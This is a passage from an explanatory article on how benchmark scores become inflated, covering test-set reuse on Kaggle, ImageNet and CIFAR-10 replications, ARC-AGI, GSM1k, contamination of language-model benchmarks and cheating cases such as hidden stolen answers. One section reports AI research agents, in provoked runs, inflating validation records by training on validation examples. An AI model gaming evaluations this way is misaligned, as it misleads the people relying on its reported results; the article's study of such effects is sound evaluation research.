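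The gain can never be negative, because the test-tuned model is by definition the best of the 30 on the test set. Its statistical significance in all 40 combinations therefore only confirms that the two rules sometimes select different models. The size of the gain is more informative. If 30 CIFAR-10 models were equally good and made independent errors, picking the best on the test set would add about 0.46 points through the winner's curse. The actual average gain was 0.12 points, and it disappeared on new data. When Fregonara and colleagues ran the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 newly collected photographs, the validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%.

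The gain from tuning on the test set can look more harmless than it is when compared with run-to-run noise, because noise helps and hurts competitors equally while test tuning always helps. The rankings held because every design got the same advantage. If the second-placed design alone had been tuned on the test set, it would have taken first place on three of the five benchmarks. On MRPC, for example, RoBERTa scored 87.1% when tuned on the test set, while DeBERTa, which beats RoBERTa when both are tuned the same way, scored 86.2% when tuned on validation data. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on test data if they say so, but their figures support this only where all competitors tune on test data.

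Random search is also a mild form of reuse, because it chooses all 30 settings without looking at any score, and only the final pick depends on the test set. Raising the number of settings to 100, with 10,000 test items, changed little for the one design tested. But the experiment does not cover a developer who studies each score before choosing the next setting, or a research field that does so for ten years.

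### AI research agents that do respond to scores

The agents that Bertran and colleagues tested are more like such a developer, since they used each validation score to choose what to try next. Some runs lasted several hundred rounds. On all eight tasks, the validation score and the score on held-out data rose together, with no visible overfitting.

The agents set 41 validation records over the eight tasks, and in 38 cases fresh agents working from the 32-token summaries also came within 5% of the original result or beat it. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the summary left out important details. For a language model whose recipe had about 30 unusual settings, the summary could be cut to 16 tokens without hurting the results. At 8 tokens it no longer specified the batch size, among other things, and the results fell sharply. The summaries did carry useful information,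 since fresh agents without one got no further than the first round of the original search.

Short descriptions matter because they limit how much a model can depend on the validation set. Suppose that the validation data can influence a model only by selecting one of M possible messages. Each message leads to one model, so there are at most M candidate models, and anyone could list them before seeing the data. The bound for entries fixed in advance then applies again. With probability 1 − δ, the score on n items is within

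√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

of the true value for all M models at once.

With one-bit feedback, the message is the pattern of records, so M is the number of possible patterns. The first submission is always a record, so M is 1 for the first record. For the seventh record in 50 submissions, M is 49!/(6! × 43!), or about 14 million. Dividing a total error probability of 5% equally among seven records then gives the margins on 5,000 items: 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. If M instead counted every possible series of 49 full scores, the margin would be about 20 points.

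A sharper version of the bound, for tasks where each answer is either right or wrong, gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The actual differences between validation and held-out scores were at most 1.9 points and always within the margins.

The bound is much less useful for the written summaries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token messages that the margin for 5,000 items is again about 20 points. The case for short recipes therefore depends on the successful reproductions and on the runs in which Bertran and colleagues provoked overfitting. Fresh agents given 128-token summaries matched none of the 38 inflated records, but they matched 58 of the other 64. Reproduction from a short summary could therefore serve as a test for overfitting. So far it has caught only crude cases, in which agents typically trained on the validation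 examples themselves. Nobody has shown that it would catch a one-point gain built up from hundreds of small choices.

### Why the damage has been small

Researchers have offered four main explanations, which can all be true at once.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania and colleagues measured how often pairs of ImageNet models agreed. Two models with 75% accuracy and independent errors would agree, meaning both be right or both be wrong, on 62.5% of the items. The real models agreed far more often than their accuracies implied, and so did models from large hyperparameter searches. This fits the CIFAR-10 result, where the gain from test tuning was only a quarter of what independent errors would produce. But some of the 30 CIFAR-10 models were also better than others, which also reduces the gain, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. Nobody can check whether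 Kaggle entries were similar in this way from the public archive, which holds only total scores and not individual predictions. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that many entrants used the same software libraries and so built similar models.

The protection that Feldman and colleagues proved for tasks with many classes may help explain the ImageNet results. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later established how much overfitting is possible for a given number of classes, submissions and test items. But the number of classes cannot explain the rest of the evidence, because Bertran and colleagues' agents also did not overfit on two tasks with only two classes, which involved income and the sentiment of film reviews. The protection is also weaker against a competent entrant than the theory suggests, because the worst-case analysis assumes an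 attacker who knows nothing about the labels. A good model has already narrowed 1,000 categories to a few plausible ones for most photographs.

**Limited use of feedback.** The majority-vote attack combines hundreds of old scores, which people seldom do. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) modelled analysts with more limited behaviour, such as giving more weight to recent results than to old ones. Their error bounds shrink as the analyst becomes more restricted, from the large bound for an attacker to the small one for entries fixed in advance. They also showed that some standard training methods behave like restricted analysts. The one-bit experiment is consistent with this account, but it shows only that good results are possible without detailed feedback. To show that people ignore such feedback when they have it, researchers would need records of why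 entrants made each change.

The short-recipe explanation has had the most direct test, and it passed. Its main weakness is that a 32-token summary is short only for a reader who already knows a lot. The fresh agents ran on Claude Opus, which was trained on years of papers about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If researchers have learned over the years which tricks suit those test images, the model's training could have covered them too, and a single word in a summary could be enough to call one up. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that a model might remember parts of the validation data, and they suggest repeating the experiment with data collected after its training. Until then, the result is better evidence of what one agent learns from a validation set in one project than of what a whole field has learned from a famous one.

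None of the four offers much protection when the test set is very small or when someone trains directly on it. They also describe contests with one main score, and Allouah and Duchi's warning about leaderboards with many criteria is still largely untested on real developers.

### The 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is the first set of grid puzzles used in ARC Prize and the contests before it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and a program has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. *ARC Prize 2024*, the organisers' own report (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), explains that the contests used the same 100 private tasks from 2020 to 2024, both for the roughly 10,000 scores that entrants received and for the final ranking. The contests therefore lacked the safeguard of Kaggle's usual two leaderboards.

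For such a small test set and so many scores, the theoretical bound on overfitting exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any amount of overfitting. The puzzles are harder to exploit because random guesses would nearly always score zero and reveal nothing. An answer is a grid of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and a program gets credit only if every cell is right. Entrants could still learn from their scores, for example by adding a rule for mirrored shapes and seeing whether the score went up.

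In mid-2024 the organisers introduced another 100 hidden tasks, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. Scores on both sets, taken from *ARC Prize 2024* and from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, allow a rough check:

| Entry | Private set, heavily reused | Semi-private set, newer |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 winner | 20% | 17% |
| 2024 winner | 53.5% | 56% |

The 2020 winner did slightly worse on the newer tasks, and the 2024 winner did slightly better. With 100 tasks in each set, the difference between the 2024 winner's two scores has a standard error of 7 points, so the figures are consistent with no overfitting but also with an inflation of 11 points. They still show that most of the progress in 2024 was real. The 2024 winner's 56% on the newer tasks is far above 33%, the best private score at the start of that year's contest, even allowing 10 points for sampling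 error. However, the organisers suspected that the sets differed in difficulty.

Larger gaps appear between scores on the hidden tasks and scores on the public evaluation tasks, whose answers anyone can download. One 2024 system scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, puts the usual drop at 10–20%, but only 13 of the 66 papers it covers report both kinds of score. These drops are poor evidence of how much reusing hidden tasks distorts scores, because developers can train on the public answers and the public tasks also seem to be easier.

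With ARC-AGI-2, introduced in 2025, the organisers began using 120 semi-private tasks for the running leaderboard and another 120 private tasks for the final ranking. They tested the puzzles on about 400 people and divided the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the sets. They also tried to exclude puzzles that a program can solve by trying huge numbers of rules. In 2020, the best single entry had solved 20% of the private tasks then in use, but 49% of those tasks were solved by at least one team, mostly through searches of this kind.

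The 2024 winner scored only 2.5% on the new puzzles, which were much harder than the old ones. The low score doesn't prove that it had overfitted to the old puzzles, because OpenAI's o3 model fell just as far, from 53% to 3%, and the organisers tested commercial models only on the semi-private tasks.

Separate test sets stop entrants from tuning to the tasks that decide the prize, even when they submit very many times. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) counted 15,154 entries in the 2025 contest. Separate sets do little to reduce sampling error, however. The 2025 winner's score of 24% on 120 tasks has a standard error of 3.9 points, while the same score on 100 tasks would have a standard error of 4.3 points.

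By then the organisers worried instead that models could train on so many similar puzzles that even unseen private ones would be mostly familiar. For the next version, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), they built interactive games and deliberately made the private ones unlike the public ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for the contest. The official leaderboard does not show scores on the public games.

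## What happens when old models meet new test sets

A Kaggle contest lasts a few months, but researchers tuned models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years, long enough to overfit to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding both test sets with the original procedure and running published models on the new images. Every model they tested lost accuracy, but the ranking hardly changed.

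### Following the original recipe

CIFAR-10 sorts small photographs into ten categories. Its makers took the photographs from a larger collection called Tiny Images and paid students to check the labels. To collect 2,000 new images, Recht and colleagues went back to Tiny Images, matched the mix of search keywords within each category, and had two graduate students on their team label the images. A first round of the experiment, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had already found accuracy drops of 4 to 10 points.

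Building a new test set for ImageNet took more work. The original photographs came from search engines and the image-sharing site Flickr, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, decided which ones fitted their category. Recht and colleagues collected Flickr photographs from about the same period, showed them to workers in grids of 48, and asked them to click every image that showed, say, a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who clicked it is called its selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the original photographs, so the team could measure selection frequencies for both old and new images. For each of the 1,000 categories, they then picked ten new photographs with roughly the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones.

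They copied ImageNet's 50,000 validation images rather than the contest's test images because most papers use the validation images to tune their models and report results. Fregonara and colleagues note that even the official example code for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, scores the model on these images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version.

### Three possible causes of a drop

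Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the populations of images that the two rounds of collection draw from. If L is a model's error rate, the change in its score has three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which years of tuning make the old score look better than the model is. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are systematically harder or easier. The third is the sampling gap, the luck of which new images happened to be drawn. (Recht and colleagues call it the generalization gap.)

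Testing a single model shows only the total gap, but each part of the gap would produce a different pattern across many models. The sampling gap is the easiest to bound. With 10,000 new images, it stays within 1 percentage point in 95% of samples and within 2 points in 99.99%.

An adaptivity gap should grow over time, since later models build on more rounds of tuning to the same test images. If half of a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% came from such tuning, accuracy on the new images would rise by only 5 points. On a plot of new accuracy against old, the line through the models would have a slope below one, and the most heavily tuned models would fall in the ranking. A distribution gap, which comes from differences between the old and new images, would lower every model's accuracy, including that of old models with little tuning, and leave the ranking largely unchanged.

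### What the old models scored

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than sampling error can explain. The table shows some of the models. Scores are based on one guess per image, so the ImageNet figures are lower than the contest results, which allowed five.

| Benchmark | Model | Old images | New images | Drop in points | Old rank | New rank |
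|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
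| ImageNet | AlexNet, the 2012 winner's network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, a method from before 2012 | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

With five guesses per image, the best ImageNet model, PNASNet, fell from 96% accuracy on the original test images to 90% on the new ones. The 2014 contest winner had scored 93% on the original images, so the drop cancels about five years of progress. PNASNet also lost its 0.4-point lead over NASNet, which came out ahead on the new images by no more than a tenth of a point.

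The relation between old and new accuracy is close to a straight line on both benchmarks:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored one point higher than another on the old ImageNet images scored about 1.11 points higher on the new ones. That slope would be below one if later models owed their lead to tuning to the old test set. Recht and colleagues conclude that the drops in accuracy come mainly from a distribution gap between the old and new images.

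They do not rule out the possibility that tuning inflated every score by the same amount, which would shift the line down without changing its slope. Checking this would require a second sample that the original makers had drawn at the same time and withheld, and Recht and colleagues knew of none. Still, it is hard to see why tuning would have inflated the scores of Fisher vectors as much as those of the networks of 2018.

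Recht and colleagues also take the slopes as a sign that more accurate models are more robust. But they sketch a simple theory of how such straight lines could arise, and it allows a simpler reading. They offer it as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The theory gives each model a skill s and assumes that the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model's accuracy is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, every model moves the same distance along the curve of Φ. That curve is flat near 100%, so a strong model loses fewer percentage points than a weak one.

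The CIFAR-10 scores fit this very well. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and the random-features model from 85.6% to 73.1%, and both falls are shifts of 0.45 standard deviations. For the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main table, the shift is between 0.42 and 0.47. A test that is harder by the same amount for every model is therefore enough to produce the slope of 1.69. On ImageNet the shift is 0.31 to 0.36. It is slightly larger for the newer networks than for the two oldest models, but the difference is about the size of the sampling error. The data are good evidence that tuning did not inflate later scores much more than earlier ones, but poor evidence that newer models handle new images better.

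### Why the new ImageNet images were harder

Recht and colleagues had followed the procedure closely, so a distribution gap of 11 points was puzzling. Selection frequencies partly explained it. The team built two more test sets from the same Flickr photographs, with different rules for how many workers had to click an image, and removed wrongly labelled images from all three by hand.

| How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
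|---|---|---|
| To match the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers clicked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most-clicked images in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changes the average score by 14 points, about the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. But it doesn't explain the drop in the first row. The old images had an average selection frequency of 71% in the same experiment, so the matched set should, if anything, have been slightly easier.

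*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching itself was flawed. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of the share of people who would click an image. When most candidates are worse than the old images, many of those with high estimates got them by luck, through the same winner's curse that affects contest entries.

Suppose, for example, that 90% of people would click a clear image and 60% would click a doubtful one. In the old test set, 80% of the images are clear because its makers had already filtered it, while only 30% of the new candidates are clear. Ten workers judge each image.

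Exactly eight of the ten workers click a clear image 19.4% of the time and a doubtful one 12.1% of the time. Among 1,000 old images, 155 clear and 24 doubtful ones get eight clicks, so 87% of that group is clear. Among 1,000 candidates, 58 clear and 85 doubtful ones do, so only 41% of the group is clear. Replacing the old images that got eight clicks with candidates that also got eight keeps the recorded selection frequency at 80% but brings in many more doubtful images.

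Matching the new test set to the old one at every possible click count, from zero to ten, produces a set in which 61% of images are clear, compared with 80% in the old one. A model that is right on 85% of clear images and 55% of doubtful ones then scores 73% on the new set, down from 79% on the old one, even though nobody tuned it to either set.

More workers per image reduce the bias but never remove it. Engstrom and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the new test set is a blend of the images the replicators wanted and the unfiltered candidates. With one plausible choice of starting distributions, unfiltered candidates make up 29% of the blend with ten workers per image and 9% with 40.

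To check whether lucky readings had inflated the new set's selection frequencies, Engstrom and colleagues showed old and new images together, each to 40 new workers. The old images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the new set had appeared to be 2 points ahead in the first experiment. The first experiment's readings could not have revealed this, because many of the images were chosen on the basis of lucky readings. The original data do contain another sign of the bias, since the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14 when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten.

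They then estimated how the models would score on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Reweighting the images by the 40-worker readings cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but some bias remained because those readings are also noisy. A standard correction, which extrapolates from the effect of leaving out one reading at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. An explicit statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5 points.

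Even the last 3.6 points may not come from tuning. Some workers click more freely than others, which adds noise that the model doesn't account for. The old images also passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by slightly different standards, while the new ones passed only one.

The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. For the models that Engstrom and colleagues tested, the slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). That fits with gains on the old images carrying over in full, but also with a loss of up to 8% of each gain. Their correction covers only ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the cause of the extra difficulty is still unclear, and a small test by Recht and colleagues suggests that people found the new images no harder than the old.

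### A fresh copy of an arithmetic test

Image models learn from a fixed training set, but language models learn from text scraped from much of the internet, which may include the test itself. Language models could therefore behave quite differently from image models on a new version of an old test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made a new version of GSM8k, a set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model.

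They took more trouble over difficulty than the image replications had. Writers aimed for the same spread in the number of solution steps as in GSM8k. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem on which the two answers differed. It also discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched. Three checks followed:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
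- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new ones may be slightly easier.
- Two language models trained before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both sets.

Scores fell by as much as 8 points on the new problems in GSM1k, and models from the same family tended to show similar drops. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and of the French company Mistral's models did worse, whatever their size. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. Scores for the leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, dropped little or not at all, and some Claude models did better.

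This pattern differs from the one on ImageNet, where every model's accuracy fell. Harder problems would have lowered the leading models' scores too, so the Phi and Mistral families must have done worse because they had somehow been fitted to GSM8k. Leaked test problems are one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest others, such as training on data collected to resemble the benchmark or choosing the final version of a model by its GSM8k score.

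A drop did not mean that a model had only memorised answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size. Mistral Large, the company's strongest model, was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a model good enough at arithmetic solves new problems equally well, even if it has seen the old ones.

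### New problems in mathematics and code

Mathematics contests supply new problems every year, and human results help to compare the difficulty of each year's set. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared how models ranked among human entrants in 2024 and 2025 on two American contests for school students, the AIME and the harder HMMT. On the AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than their 2025 results implied, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller on the HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in the training data.

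Those figures are imprecise. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 7 points, and the difference between two years has a standard error of about 10. All the models were also tested on the same problems, so if the 2024 set happened to suit language models better than it suited students, many models would land above the human line together. The contrast with the HMMT and the size of the largest gap are better evidence than the number of models affected.

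A drop in score on a newer test can mislead if it isn't adjusted for difficulty. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on the 2025 problems, which appeared after its training. The model finished its reasoning on 62% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and it correctly answered every new problem on which it finished. The paper attributes the drop mainly to harder problems.

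The strongest models of 2026 score so high on new contests of this kind that any drop from older ones can only be small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists three models with scores of 97% to 99% on the AIME of February 2026, though it appeared nine months after the contest, by which time the problems could have entered training data. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the USA Math Olympiad of March 2026, which requires full proofs. Research mathematics leaves more room for a drop, but *EternalMath* (2026) found only a negligible one when it compared scores on problems drawn from papers published before and after December 2025, the training cutoff it assumed for recent leading models.

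A model can score equally well on old and new tests but get its answers differently. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, set to low effort, correctly answered two AIME 2025 problems in about ten tokens each, too few for any working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest. The model had probably seen the older answers, though two problems are a small sample.

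The large drops that remain are in code, at least for smaller models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs in well-known public software projects for models to fix. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini fixed 46.8% of them but only 17.3% of 110 bugs reported after its release. Nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, so the 30-point gap alone is weak evidence.

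The main experiment avoids that problem by keeping the bugs and disguising the projects. The program that runs the test renames files, classes and functions (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reorders and rewrites some of the code, and rephrases the bug report, without changing how the software behaves.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
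| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini model was tested only on the 300 bugs that other models seemed to have memorized best, so its drop is not comparable with the rest. For the other three, new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while a rephrased bug report lowered them by at most 2.

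To test whether unfamiliar names make any project harder to work on, Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects containing the 110 newer bugs. GPT-5.4-mini fixed 17.3% of these bugs, the same share as before. This only weakly supports their view that familiarity had raised scores on the old set, because the model fixed just 19 of the newer bugs, and losing the same fraction as on the old set would have meant four or five fewer. The disguised features account for at most 11 points of its 30-point gap, and the rest may be due to difficulty. Three of the four models are small, cheap versions, so the experiment does not show how far the scores of the strongest coding models of late 2026 would fall.

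### A score is a fact about a test

Even small changes in wording can change a model's score. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions of several benchmarks and retested 34 language models on them. Only a few models kept a stable score and very few improved, but the ranking of the 34 models stayed largely the same.

A ranking can survive such changes because every entrant takes the same test, and a test that is harder for all of them mostly leaves their order unchanged. On GSM1k, however, models that had been fitted to the old problems lost ground to models that had not. Absolute scores depend on which test items were chosen. PNASNet scored 82.9% on the photographs that one group of workers approved for ImageNet and 72.2% on photographs that another group approved under nearly the same instructions. Claims that a program has passed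 "human level" on ImageNet usually compare its score with a human score on the old images. Recht and colleagues warn that a lead of a few points there means little when the choice of images can change a model's accuracy by 14 points.

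## Leaked data, private attempts and other ways to a false lead

The small gaps between public and private scores on Kaggle show that teams rarely gained much by tuning to the public leaderboard, but they don't rule out leaked test data. A team that has the hidden answers does equally well on both leaderboards, and so does a model trained on the test items.

### Extra submissions and stolen answers

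ImageNet's organisers let each group submit to their test server twice a week. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times, according to a notice from ImageNet (2015). More than 40 of those submissions fell within five days in March. The Register (2015) reported that the team claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft.

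The organisers pointed out that extra submissions can inflate a team's best score through luck (the winner's curse) and through using test scores to guide development (adaptive reuse). The extra gain from luck was probably tiny. An error rate of 4.58% on 100,000 photographs has a standard error of 0.066 points, so the best of 200 equally good models with independent errors would look about 0.18 points better than it was. A team that kept to the limit could have made about 48 submissions in the same period, for an expected gain of 0.15 points, only 0.03 less. Similar models make many of the same errors, which shrinks both figures. The gain from using test scores to guide development is harder to estimate. Feldman and colleagues proved a limit on it for tasks with many classes, which comes to roughly 0.2 points for 200 scores if it carries over to five guesses per photograph and the unknown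 constants are ignored. Gains of this size could matter because Baidu led Google by only 0.22 points. They would not have mattered in 2012, when the winner led by ten points.

The organisers noticed the submissions on 14 May, said the results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked the team to stay away for 12 months. The team apologised for exceeding the limit. Baidu then dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that "we didn't break any rules".

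The fraud in a Kaggle contest on pet adoption was cruder but much harder to see. Entrants had to predict how quickly pets listed on the Malaysian site PetFinder.my would find a home, and the site planned to use the winning programs to improve its listings. A team called BestPetting took first place and $10,000. Nine months after the contest closed, Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth while still at school, was helping the site use the winning programs when he found encoded answers to the test items in BestPetting's code. The team had probably scraped the answers from Kaggle or PetFinder.my. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* describes how the team hid them behind layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict", and used a true answer for only one pet in ten to make the result look realistic.

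Minixhofer calculated that the program would have scored about 0.43 without the stolen answers, placing it about 100th. Vice reported a winning score of 0.912 out of 1, but that doesn't fit the rest of its account, because correcting one prediction in ten removes about a tenth of the error, which would raise the score from 0.43 to about 0.49. If the winning score was closer to 0.49, a gain of about 0.06 was enough to climb roughly a hundred places.

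Kaggle disqualified the team in 2020 and permanently banned one of its members. The private leaderboard didn't protect against this cheating because the team had answers to the private items too. Any checks Kaggle made before the team got its prize also missed the disguise, which was discovered only when someone read the code line by line.

How often competitors cheat is unknown. Vice calls cheating on Kaggle "not uncommon" but gives no count. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests, but that comparison can't show how often people used stolen answers, because stolen answers raise both scores together.

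### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed test set to steal. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

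A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

A company can still gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for such versions in battles they collected from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

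The size of the advantage is disputed, and the paper gives two figures. In its summary, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, while in its main text, testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures come from a simulation in which the variants' scores scatter around an average of 1,200, and the gain depends almost entirely on how much scatter the simulation assumes. By the arithmetic of the winner's curse, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 variants requires only 27.

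LMArena made this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which puts the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. A rough calculation supports this. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14. The gain is larger with fewer votes. The best of 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each would gain about 22 points.

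Singh and colleagues also tested this in practice by entering the same Cohere model twice under different labels. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, which is true, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company exploits exactly this kind of noise when it publishes the higher-scoring copy. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, though part of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

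If one variant is better, publishing it is ordinary product development, and LMArena says that helping companies find their best model is good. The lead is false only to the extent that it reflects luck, or if the public gets a different model from the one tested. The second problem arose with Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "customized" to appeal to human voters. LMArena added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its rules.

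LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Its first reply had stressed that it publishes scores only for released models. Willison objected that a company can still submit dozens of variants, release the one that scores highest and leave the other scores unpublished.

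Singh and colleagues had asked for a cap of, for example, three variants at a time and for permanent publication of every score. Arena has since changed its rules in other ways. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 18 September 2025 the site began to mark a score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before release. The mark stays until enough new votes have come in. The rules of 30 April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow several private variants, and a company may withdraw an unreleased model during testing. A company that shows a model on the site before its general release must now confirm in writing that it is identical to the released version.

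If the old votes still count, new ones remove the effect of luck only gradually. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point bias to about 7. The 2025 counts show that private testing was routine for a few large companies over three months on one site, but they don't show how many variants companies have tested since.

### Test items in the training data

Contamination raises a score when a model recalls an answer instead of working it out. It can happen without dishonesty, because many benchmarks and their solutions are published online.

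A developer can look for contamination by searching the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrased tasks. Such a search covers only the data that the developer thinks to include.

Outsiders usually have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. One method, mentioned in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), is to shuffle the order of a benchmark's items. A model trained on the published file may assign a higher probability to the original order than to a shuffled one, while a model that has never seen the file should not favour either. Other checks use new or disguised test items, as in the experiments on school arithmetic and software bugs. Even so,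 Dhar and colleagues note, it is difficult to tell memorisation from real generalisation.

No one can say what share of published scores is inflated in this way. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) cites earlier work that found widespread contamination. But Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that most models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that third parties can't measure it without access to the training data.

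Partly for this reason, OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026 that it no longer recommended SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had released in August 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI said in a later post that SWE-bench Verified also had fundamental design problems. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This could be real progress, but public tasks can leak too, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish progress from leaks.

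### Practising for the test

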